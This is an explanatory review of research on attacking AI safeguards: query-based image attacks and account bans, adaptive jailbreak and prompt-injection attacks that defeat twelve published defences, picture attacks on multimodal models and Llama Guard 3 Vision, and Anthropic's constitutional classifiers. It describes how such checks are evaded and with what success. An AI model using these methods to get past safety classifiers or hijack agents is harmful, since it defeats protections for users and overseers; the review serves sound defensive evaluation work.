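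Attackers can evade a detector that rejects only pictures that are almost identical by sending more varied ones. A stricter detector that also rejects merely similar pictures will block honest users who upload several photographs of the same scene. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive mathematical upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

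### Counting flagged queries

Researchers usually measure the cost of a query attack by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many real systems. A social media site doesn't mind if someone uploads hundreds of harmless holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account that repeatedly uploads pictures its filter recognises as pornographic. They therefore propose the cost

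total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c₁

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c₁ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. A query counts as flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden category, whether or not the classifier is right.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure because about half or more of their queries get flagged. The researchers first tested this on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, treating each picture's original category as the forbidden one. The RayS attack needed 328 queries to bring the median change to the image down to 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. HopSkipJump, which also uses only the classifier's labels, needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged.

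Debenedetti and colleagues then modified the attacks to send more harmless-looking queries and fewer flagged ones. On three test tasks, their version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach the same limit, less than half as many as the original, but it made two to three times as many queries in total.

The trade-off was much worse for attacks that minimise the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any colour value. The modified versions of these attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the most effective ones needed hundreds of times as many queries overall. The researchers consider them impractical unless avoiding one flagged query is worth making about 1,000 harmless ones.

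They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original RayS needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 of them were flagged. Changes of this size, four times the usual limit, were visible but did not hide what the picture showed. The detector was much harder to evade than the research models, probably because it accepted only whole-number colour values and so blocked the very fine adjustments these attacks normally make.

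The company behind the detector charged the same for every query and did not penalise flagged ones. To estimate the effect of penalties, Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rules, which at the time blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandoned each account once it was blocked would need about 25 accounts to get one picture past the detector with the original attack, and 12 with the modified one. The attacker could use fewer accounts by waiting for each block to end.

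Account bans therefore make an attack harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends on how easily attackers can open or buy new accounts. Bans also do little against transfer attacks, because the attacker can prepare the picture without querying the target. The researchers did not design the modified attacks to avoid stateful detection, so a site that compared successive queries might catch them even if few of their queries were flagged.

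### How much restricted access adds

The gain from restricting access depends on the defence. It is modest for a classifier that is already robust, at 7 to 10 points in Croce and Hein's tests with Square Attack.

A defence designed against outside attackers can score well only because those attackers have restricted access. PubDef achieves 88.6% accuracy against transfer attacks but 0% against an attacker with full access. A high score against outsiders is therefore poor evidence that a model would resist someone who could read its parameters.

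PubDef's 88.6% is also about 15 points above the 73.71% that the leading CIFAR-10 classifier scores under full-access attack. Sitawarin and colleagues reached that score without the hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the leading classifier needed. The 15 points are only a rough estimate of how much secrecy can add to the best available score, because the two tests are scored differently. On RobustBench, a picture counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks, while PubDef's score is its accuracy under the single attack that lowers accuracy most across the whole dataset. Applying RobustBench's stricter rule to all 264 attacks could lower PubDef's score but not raise it.

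Most of this gain depends on the attacker being unable to use repeated queries to search for adversarial images. PubDef's accuracy fell to 8.8% after 1,000 queries, and the detectors meant to stop such searches failed against adaptive attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with added noise, but not together with stateful detection or account bans, so they didn't measure how well a company could do with all of these protections at once.

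These tests also keep the benchmarks' limit on how much an attacker may change an image, but a real service cannot impose that limit on someone trying to upload a forbidden image.

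## Language-model defences tested with and without knowledge of the defence

Developers have often tested a language-model defence against a fixed list of older attacks, or against attacks found by an automated search that never ran against that defence. Two groups of researchers repeated such tests with attacks adapted to each defence, and most of the defences' scores fell from near perfect to almost zero.

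### One attack prepared in two ways

Chen and colleagues ran the same attack twice against each of six defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack appends 20 tokens, chosen by an automated search, to a harmful request. In the first test, the search ran on the undefended model, and the researchers then tried the finished prompt on the defended one. In the second, the search ran on the complete system, including the defence. The researchers call the first test black-box, but it resembles the transfer attacks of image research, because the attacker cannot query the defended system during the search.

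Four of the defences treat a given prompt the same way every time. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, which usually includes strings found by automated search. The in-context defence gives the model examples of refusals, the self-reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, and PAT adds a passage its developers tuned against attacks. The other two alter each prompt at random before the model reads it. "Uniform" replaces about a quarter of the tokens with random ones, and "absorb" blanks out about a quarter. A second model then tries to restore the original text.

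The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused. The middle column gives the defence's lowest score across six attacks, all prepared on the undefended model.

| Defence | Main attack, prepared on the undefended model | Worst of six attacks prepared on the undefended model | Main attack, prepared on the complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
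| Perplexity filter | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| In-context defence | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| PAT | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Uniform (random) | 100% | 73% | 82% |
| Absorb (random) | 100% | 69% | 80% |

The four fixed defences stopped nearly all attacks in the first test and none in the second. The results were similar for two older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. With these defences, they refused 70% to 100% of requests when the search had run on the undefended model, but at most 2% when it had run on the complete system.

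Using a single attack for both tests can exaggerate how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence, because one who doesn't know it can still try several attacks. On Llama-3 this makes little difference. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter scored 98% against the main attack but 24% against the best of the other five, and the self-reminder fell from 86% to 26%. An attacker who had never seen either defence could therefore get about three quarters of the requests past it.

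The experiment was small enough that one request changes a score by two percentage points, and the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The judge was also crude, since it checked only for ten set refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a successful attack. A score of 0% therefore means that the model never used any of those phrases, though its replies may not all have been useful. Both tests used the same judge, so its crudeness probably doesn't explain the gap between the results, but may have widened it.

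The results show only that a high score in the first test isn't evidence of a high score in the second. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that the four defences are useless. Most real attackers know less than the one in the second test, and a filter that stops them still has some value.

### Why the random defences' scores are only ceilings

The uniform and absorb defences scored 82% and 80% against the attack on the complete system, but these figures are upper limits that a better attack would probably lower. The attack compares candidate prompts and keeps the best. Because the defences change each candidate at random, a better prompt can score worse by chance, and the search did not converge reliably even within 1,000 steps. Randomness had similarly inflated the scores of the image defences that used it to hide their gradients. A third random defence, SmoothLLM, scored 64% on the same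 model, but Chen and colleagues suspect that absorb scored higher only because its greater randomness made it harder to attack.

Their own results support this suspicion. One of the six attacks, ICA, uses prompts that resemble the long, natural-looking ones people write. The researchers prepared it without any knowledge of the defence, yet Vicuna with the uniform defence refused only 16% of the requests, compared with 82% under the attack that ran on the complete system. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so the better-informed search must have missed many prompts that work. The comparison is imperfect because ICA's prompts can be much longer than 20 tokens, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20. The defence even did harm under ICA, since Vicuna without it refused 66% of the requests.

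Chen and colleagues give another reason for doubt. When they added a short sentence to a harmful request asking the model not to answer, a safety detector with absorb's random blanking classified the request as safe. This shows that a few added words can change the detector's classification. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could get harmful help, because a model asked not to answer normally wouldn't.

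A mathematical proof can supply a minimum to set against these ceilings. Suppose a detector checks many randomly blanked copies of a request, each token disappearing with probability β, and let p be the share of copies that it flags as harmful. An attacker then changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the blanking hides all the changed tokens, and the copy looks exactly like a copy of the original request. For the altered request, the share of flagged copies is therefore at least

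p − (1 − βᵈ)

If the detector flags every copy of the original, p is 1 and the guaranteed minimum share of flagged copies is βᵈ. With β at one quarter, this share is about 0.00006 for seven changed tokens and 0.000015 for eight. The researchers set the detector to reject a request if more than 0.000046 of its copies looked harmful, so even then the guarantee covers seven changes but not eight. At 20 changes, the guaranteed share is about one in a trillion.

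The guarantee depends heavily on that low threshold, which lets the detector reject a request when only about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. In tests that let the attacker substitute tokens anywhere in the request, raising the threshold to one in ten reduced the average guarantee to zero tokens. The proofs also cover only the detector, not the language model's answer, and only substituted tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

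### Testing against the complete system mattered more than gradients

In the second test, the search could use the model's internal scores and run against the defence, so the drop in refusals from 100% to zero could have several causes. Chen and colleagues separated these causes for the perplexity filter by changing one part of the attack at a time, in the experiment described earlier that compared searches with and without gradients. The table also includes the other changes they tested, and its figures are averages over three runs.

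| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard version, run on the complete system without gradients | 88.0% |
| Gradients added | 42.7% |
| Each search starts from scratch instead of from the last result | 36.0% |
| Text divided into tokens differently during the search and the final test | 9.3% |
| Search run on the undefended model only | 8.0% |

Gradients may have been a poor guide because many defences block or allow a prompt outright, with no smooth measure of how close it came to getting through. The standard version instead tried random replacements for single tokens and kept those that worked best on the whole system.

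The researchers estimate that adding gradients lowered the success rate by 37 to 53 percentage points, but that range reflects only differences between requests, not the wide variation between runs. Even the best run with gradients succeeded less often than all three runs of the standard version, which succeeded 86% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that gradients were unnecessary against this filter, but a test of one filter on one small model cannot show that they never help against text defences.

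The token result shows that full-access tests in general can overstate robustness. The attacker could use the whole defence and all of the model's scores, but the final test split the text into slightly different tokens from those used during the attack. Success fell to 9.3%, almost as low as for an attacker who ignored the defence. A developer whose testing software had the same fault could mistakenly report over 90% robustness against an attacker with full access.

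The standard attack needs the model's internal scores and 51,200 evaluations for each request, which took about 11 minutes on average. When the attack could run for up to 500 steps instead of 100, its success rate rose to 99.3%.

### Twelve defences, and what each attacker could see

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or calendar entry, to make the agent act against its user.

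The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. For most defences, a language model proposed texts, received the target's responses and a rating from another model, and tried again, with up to 800 queries per scenario. For others, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on the results of its attempts. Those attackers also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The researchers used gradients to attack only one defence.

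| Kind of defence | Defence | What the attacker could use | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The agent's responses | 95% or more |
| Added instructions | RPO | The model's word probabilities and a harm classifier's score | 98% (96% with gradients) |
| Retraining | Circuit Breakers | The model's word probabilities and a harm classifier's score | 100% |
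| Retraining | StruQ | The model's word probabilities | 100% |
| Retraining | MetaSecAlign | The agent's responses | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | The agent's responses, the detector's verdict and its confidence score | 90% to 94% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Word probabilities, including those for the defence's secret key | Every attempt passed the check |
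| Hidden check | MELON | The agent's responses, with or without knowledge of the defence | 76% without, 95% with |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the defences faced different tasks. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a phrase chosen by the attacker, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent carry out an unauthorised action. An attack on Data Sentinel had to pass its check and make the model do a different task, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are less likely to affect these results than those of Chen and colleagues.

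Spotlighting marks the trusted part of a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. These additions did almost nothing to stop attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with and without them.

Retraining failed, as it had with some image classifiers, because the developers trained their models on attacks prepared in advance, which did not protect them against new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training gave image classifiers meaningful robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed.

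PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by an agent built on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 74% without a defence to 39%. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 72%, but successful attacks barely fell. Some of PIGuard's advantage may therefore come from blocking harmless material as well, and a company that loosened the filter to satisfy its users could lose that advantage.

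### Fixed prompts and adaptive search on the same agents

The defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, were also tested against a fixed attack text supplied with the benchmark. The next table compares the success rates of the fixed text and the adaptive search on two commercial models whose parameters are secret.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
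|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that text could report a perfect score for any defence. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of the scenarios against the same undefended model. Since there was no defence to learn about, the difference came entirely from a better attack and more attempts.

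The results on GPT-5 Mini also weaken the claim that all the defences failed, because Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each lowered the search's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would bring high success rates on this model too, but they didn't test this. They left out some scenarios for Protect AI alone, so its 81% figure doesn't mean that the detector made the model weaker.

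The study shows that 12 defences of certain kinds failed, but this doesn't mean every possible defence would. The researchers left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text cannot change an existing plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, these systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

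### Knowing the design and being able to practise

MELON is the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked both with and without information about how it works. It runs an agent twice, first with the user's request and then with an instruction to summarise the material the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request is unlikely to be the cause, so MELON flags the material as a probable injection. The defence relies on attackers not knowing about the second run.

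An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded on 76% of the scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B, by finding texts through trial and error that worked only in the first run. An attacker with the paper and full implementation details succeeded on 95%. Without a defence, the same search succeeded on 100%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 points.

That result seems to conflict with the one for the perplexity filter on Llama-3, where an attacker who ignored the defence almost always failed. But MELON's uninformed attacker submitted texts to the defended agent, saw the responses and revised its next attempt, whereas the other attacker prepared a prompt elsewhere and submitted it once. Testing attacks on the defended system seems to matter more than having a description of it. Feng and colleagues had found the same with image detectors. For language models,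 the evidence that separates these two effects comes from one defence on one model.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that would take over an agent on AgentDojo. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, and they received no confidence scores from detectors. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which someone who plants text in a stranger's email normally cannot do.

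The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and one person's success was enough, while the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

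Single attempts in the contest usually failed, and MELON made them fail more often on some models. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. On Grok 4, Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 10.9% to 2.7%, and Prompt Sandwiching lowered it from 14.3% to 7.8%. On several other models, however, a higher share of submissions worked with these defences than without them. Against Gemini-2.5 Flash, the success rate was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, perhaps because participants reused texts that had already worked. A defence that eventually fails may still force an attacker to make many more attempts, and this effect is lost if a test records only whether anyone ever got through.

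Some of these rates are hard to reconcile with a success in every scenario. On one task, 0.0% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5, with or without the Protect AI detector. Successes may have been rare enough to round to zero. The contest also counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished the user's own task, a condition that the comparison with automated search did not impose.

### Access or weak testing

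Much of the change in these scores comes from better attacks, and little of it from full access to the model. The search that took over Gemini-2.5 Pro used the agent's responses, without its parameters or gradients. It also succeeded 90% of the time when Google's Model Armor, whose design is secret, screened the material. RPO was the only defence tested against attacks both with and without gradients, and the results were almost equal.

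*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, attributes the failures to attackers who have gradients or can probe a defence's decisions. Only the probing explanation fits these results. The paper also reports an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight prompt-injection defences tested.

Companies control how much a user can probe. A service could withhold the detectors' confidence scores, the word probabilities used against the jailbreak defences and StruQ, and certainly the probabilities for Data Sentinel's secret key. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the automated attacks without this information, so their results do not show how much it helped. Human participants beat detectors without seeing a confidence score, which suggests that the scores are not essential. The participants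 did see the agent's reasoning, which a company could also hide.

The number of attempts an attacker gets is another form of access. When the search succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini, it typically needed 58 queries, and against MELON on the same model it needed 110. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which automated attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time when only their first message counted. A test with one attempt therefore cannot predict how often attacks will succeed when a service allows hundreds.

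Some developers now test their defences against adaptive attackers from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues as the reason for training a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers almost always succeeded against undefended models. The new training method reduced their success more than an older method did on four of five models, but neither method made Gemma-4-E4B-it robust.

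*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) re-attacked the final version of a guard for AI agents and found that it still gave some protection. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but reduced that of attacks that tamper with a task's specification only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The attacker had three rounds to refine each attempt, so these figures are weak evidence of how the guard would perform against someone who could make 800.

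Chatbot users can usually query the complete system many times but see only its replies. Neither of the main studies measured how well a jailbreak defence holds up against a persistent user with this kind of access. Nasr and colleagues gave it to attackers in some of their prompt-injection tests, but their automated attacks on the two jailbreak defences also used word probabilities. Chen and colleagues gave jailbreakers either no chance to query the defended system or access to its internal scores.

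## Models that read both pictures and text, attacked with full access

Image classifiers and language models differ in many ways besides the attacker's access, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a gap in their scores. A multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give an attacker full access to it and let them change only the picture or only the text. In 2023, picture attacks on such models almost always worked, while text attacks mostly failed. By late 2024, text attacks worked about as often as picture attacks in at least one test, although they needed far more computation.

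### The 2023 comparisons

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make chat models produce toxic words. They began with two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model trained to avoid harmful output. ARCA succeeded up to 61% of the time against LLaMA and up to 84% against the older GPT-2, neither of which had that training.

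The researchers then attacked four models that also read pictures. These models convert a picture into a list of vectors, which the language model processes much like the vectors that stand for words. The picture attack succeeded every time on all four, within 500 steps. One of the four, LLaVA, contains a version of Vicuna, the model that had resisted almost every text attack.

The picture attacker had more freedom because it could change every pixel by any amount, although small changes were enough. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared the two kinds of attack more evenly. They ran both on the same version of LLaVA and gave the text attack 32 tokens, which they say is the number a picture takes up in that model. They also used GCG, a newer and stronger text attack. Picture attacks still did better, succeeding more than 80% of the time for each of four goals, including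 overriding the model's safety training.

The text attacks on Vicuna could have failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on huge numbers of short token sequences and noted words that it produced only about once in a million tries. They then tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced one of those words. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

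When an attack misses almost nine in ten known solutions, its failure is poor evidence that a model has no weaknesses. The test cases used harmless words and an old, small model, so they measured the attacks rather than Vicuna's robustness. But the researchers conjectured that better text attacks would also break models like Vicuna, and results from GCG soon supported this. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found that GCG got Vicuna-7B to answer 79% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without an attack. The goals differed, so the 79% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%.

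### Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision

In November 2024, Meta tested both kinds of attack on *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), a safeguard classifier that reads a conversation and labels either the user's prompt or the assistant's reply as safe or unsafe. The attacker had full access to the classifier and tried to make it label harmful material as safe.

They tested picture attacks on 100 harmful conversations with a picture, and GCG text attacks on another 100 with only text. The table gives the share of harmful prompts or replies that the classifier labelled safe.

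| What the classifier judged | What the attacker changed | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, by up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, by up to 128/255 | 21% | 82% |
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, without limit (255/255) | 21% | 82% |
| Text-only prompt | Text added to the prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Reply, with a picture in the prompt | Picture, by up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% |
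| Reply, with a picture in the prompt | Picture, by up to 128/255 | 6% | 27% |
| Reply, with a picture in the prompt | Picture, without limit (255/255) | 6% | 27% |
| Reply, text only | Text added to the prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Reply, text only | Text added to the reply | 16% | 75% |

For prompts, changing the picture no longer had a clear advantage over adding text. Before the attack, the classifier caught 79 of the prompts with pictures. Small changes to the picture got 49 of these (62%) past it, while added text got 68 of 96 prompts (71%) past it. With no limit on how much the picture could change, the picture attack succeeded 77% of the time.

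The two attacks behind these figures took different amounts of effort. Both ran for at most 100 steps, but the text attack tried 64 candidates at each step, or up to 6,400 in total. The attacks were also tested on different sets of conversations, and the developers advise against using this classifier for text-only conversations.

The picture attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Carlini and colleagues had succeeded every time with unlimited changes and up to 500 steps, while Meta's attack succeeded 82% of the time. More steps might have raised that figure. But the classifier could still read the harmful words in the prompt, so some prompts may have been impossible to disguise with a picture alone.

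When the classifier judged replies, the location of the attack mattered more than whether it changed a picture or text. A small change to the picture in the prompt got 17% of the previously caught replies past the classifier, and adding text to the prompt also got 17% past it. Adding text to the reply got 70% past it. Chi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the reply and is largely unaffected by attacks in the prompt. They recommend checking both prompts and replies.

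The attack on the reply would be difficult for an outsider, who would have to make the guarded model include exactly the right text in its answer, usually without seeing the answer that the classifier had blocked. Chi and colleagues therefore regard their results as a reasonable upper limit on how vulnerable the classifier is in practice. But they tried only one attack on pictures and one on text, and a better attack could get more harmful material past the classifier.

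### Newer results for pictures

Pictures remain an effective way to attack open multimodal models. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single picture overrode safeguards more often than universal text prompts did, with success rates of up to 93% on some models.

Adversarial training, which produced the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers, has also improved defences for pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested versions of LLaVA on four sets of questions about pictures. The standard version's average accuracy was 54.6%. It fell to 12.5% when an attacker with full access changed the pictures by up to 8/255, and to zero under a stronger attack with the same limit.

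The researchers then replaced the part of the model that reads pictures with one already trained adversarially on a very large collection of captioned pictures. This version scored 51.9% on unaltered pictures, 32.5% under the first attack and 25.9% under the stronger one. Further adversarial training of the rest of the model raised the score under the stronger attack to 30.2%. The same training failed on the standard version, which still scored zero under the stronger attack and did worse on unaltered pictures.

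Adding random noise to each picture also protected the standard model, even when the attacker had prepared for noise. But Malik and colleagues say this protection does not hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they recommend it only against outsiders.

Safeguard classifiers that read pictures are still easy to fool. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make four of them, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, classify harmless pictures as unsafe. Meta's researchers had mentioned this kind of attack in 2024 but dismissed it as not useful. Shi and colleagues suggest that a service's competitor could spread altered pictures online so that the service rejects requests from honest users.

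The attacker could not know what a user would write alongside the picture. Changes of up to 8/255 still triggered false alarms for 70% to 81% of the pictures, depending on the classifier and the set of pictures, and changes of up to 16/255 did so for 76% to 86%. Without an attack, the rate was at most 0.4%. Compressing or blurring the pictures first helped only a little. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision, the best of these steps lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 61.4%.

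Pictures prepared for one classifier fooled the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the classifiers process pictures. A company that kept its classifier's parameters secret might therefore block nearly all of these attacks. However, the researchers did not try to make the pictures work on other models, because an attacker who ran a rival service would not want to disrupt their own classifier. Rahmatullaev and colleagues prepared pictures using several models at once and report that these also worked on other models.

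All of these tests used models with published parameters, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change. Let L(x) measure how close input x comes to the attacker's goal, and let gⱼ be the gradient for the j-th number in the input. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If the attacker may change each number by up to ε, the best choice under this formula is to move every number by ε in the direction its gradient indicates. The total gain is then about

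ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Each term is tiny, but a picture has many of them. Llama Guard 3 Vision reads a picture as four blocks of 560 by 560 pixels, or about 3.8 million colour values. The attacker can take a small step, compute new gradients and repeat, so the prediction stays fairly accurate. Stored pictures allow only whole-number colour values, but these are close enough together that rounding barely weakens the attack. Bailey and colleagues rounded their finished pictures and still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

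Text has no equivalent of a small step, because the model represents each token by a vector from a fixed list and the attacker can only swap one for another. Replacing vector a with vector b should change L by about g · (b − a), but this estimate is reliable only for small changes, and the two vectors may be far apart. A text attack can use gradients to suggest promising replacements, but it must run the model to find out which ones work.

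Text attacks therefore take much more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Jain and colleagues estimate that they take 100,000 to a million times as much. An image attack can succeed after a single gradient calculation, while the GCG attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations.

Text attacks also struggle to meet two goals at once. Jain and colleagues gave an attacker full access to a perplexity filter and had it search for prompts that would both pass as natural text and get a harmful answer. As they put more weight on natural-looking text, the attack soon did worse than making the harmful request directly. They expect that an image attack would quickly overcome this kind of defence. The filter seems to have succeeded because the search was weak, since Chen and colleagues later got past a perplexity filter on most requests. Their attacks succeeded more often without gradients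 than with them.

The time it takes to generate text attacks is a problem for defenders too, because adversarial training needs a constant supply of new attacks. Developers of image models can make each attack in fewer than ten gradient steps, but a single text attack can take hours. Jain and colleagues instead trained models on attack prompts written by people, but the models still answered at least 95% of harmful requests under attack.

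Text-only models may be harder to attack partly because fewer inputs lead to harmful output, and not only because the searches for those inputs are weak. A picture can give the language model combinations of numbers that no word produces, so the success of picture attacks proves that some inputs lead to harmful output, but not that any sequence of words would. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues offered their claim about text only as a conjecture.

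### What a white-box score on text is worth

At least with current methods, full access helps text attackers less than image attackers, because gradients are a poor guide to text. A language model that isn't robust can get a high white-box score because the attack was weak. The same score is better evidence of robustness for an image classifier, because image attacks usually come closer to the worst case. Standard image attacks almost reached the proven limit on one CIFAR-10 model, whereas the text attack ARCA missed most of the solutions that Carlini and colleagues knew existed.

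Newer searches are much stronger than ARCA, but even in 2025, human contestants collectively beat Nasr and colleagues' automated search. So giving a text attacker the model's parameters is not enough to make a test as demanding as an image benchmark. Carlini and colleagues want text attacks to pass tests with known solutions before researchers rely on them to measure robustness.

Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that text attacks might or might not improve quickly. If someone finds a much better way to search through text, white-box scores for language models could fall sharply even if the models don't change.

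## Anthropic's separate classifiers around Claude

Meta publishes the parameters of Llama Guard 3 Vision, so anyone can test that safeguard classifier with full access. Anthropic, which develops Claude, keeps its safeguard classifiers secret, so outsiders can test them only by sending prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. People who attacked these systems from outside usually failed, and those who succeeded often needed dozens of hours. Neither paper's human tests gave attackers the full access that image benchmarks give.

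### From written rules to a filter

The classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training starts with a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemistry, for example, permit explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with obtaining restricted ones.

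A language model trained to answer every request then writes questions for each category, together with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers expand this collection by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the first prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add ordinary, harmless conversations collected from contractors.

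The rules about harmless content are as necessary as the rules about harmful content. Adding examples generated from the harmless-content rules improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about everything else without blocking too many honest users.

The original system has two classifiers, both of them language models retrained for the task. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. The output classifier reads only Claude's answer and updates its score after every token, so the system can stop an answer halfway through. Its training minimises

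λN + L(p₁, y) + L(p₂, y) + … + L(p_T, y)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, y records whether the complete answer is harmful, pₜ is the classifier's estimate of this after t tokens, and L measures the error. N measures how well the classifier still predicts the next word, and λ is the weight given to that. Including N helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language.

The system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. The developers gradually build this into the training by setting

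pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the classifier's score at token t and ω rises from 0 to 1. Using the maximum from the start would have made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would have affected the result.

Stopping an answer halfway may be too late if the beginning already contains something harmful. In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts on a later version, this happened 1.17% of the time.

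### Paid attackers and a public challenge

Anthropic first offered outsiders money to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants and counted 183 as active. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may overstate their hours.

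To earn up to $15,000, participants had to find one jailbreak that would get Claude to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was designed, but they could only send prompts and read the replies. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which of its answers had passed, and try once more. To count as active, a participant had to trigger at least three blocks, so Anthropic evidently didn't ban people after one or two.

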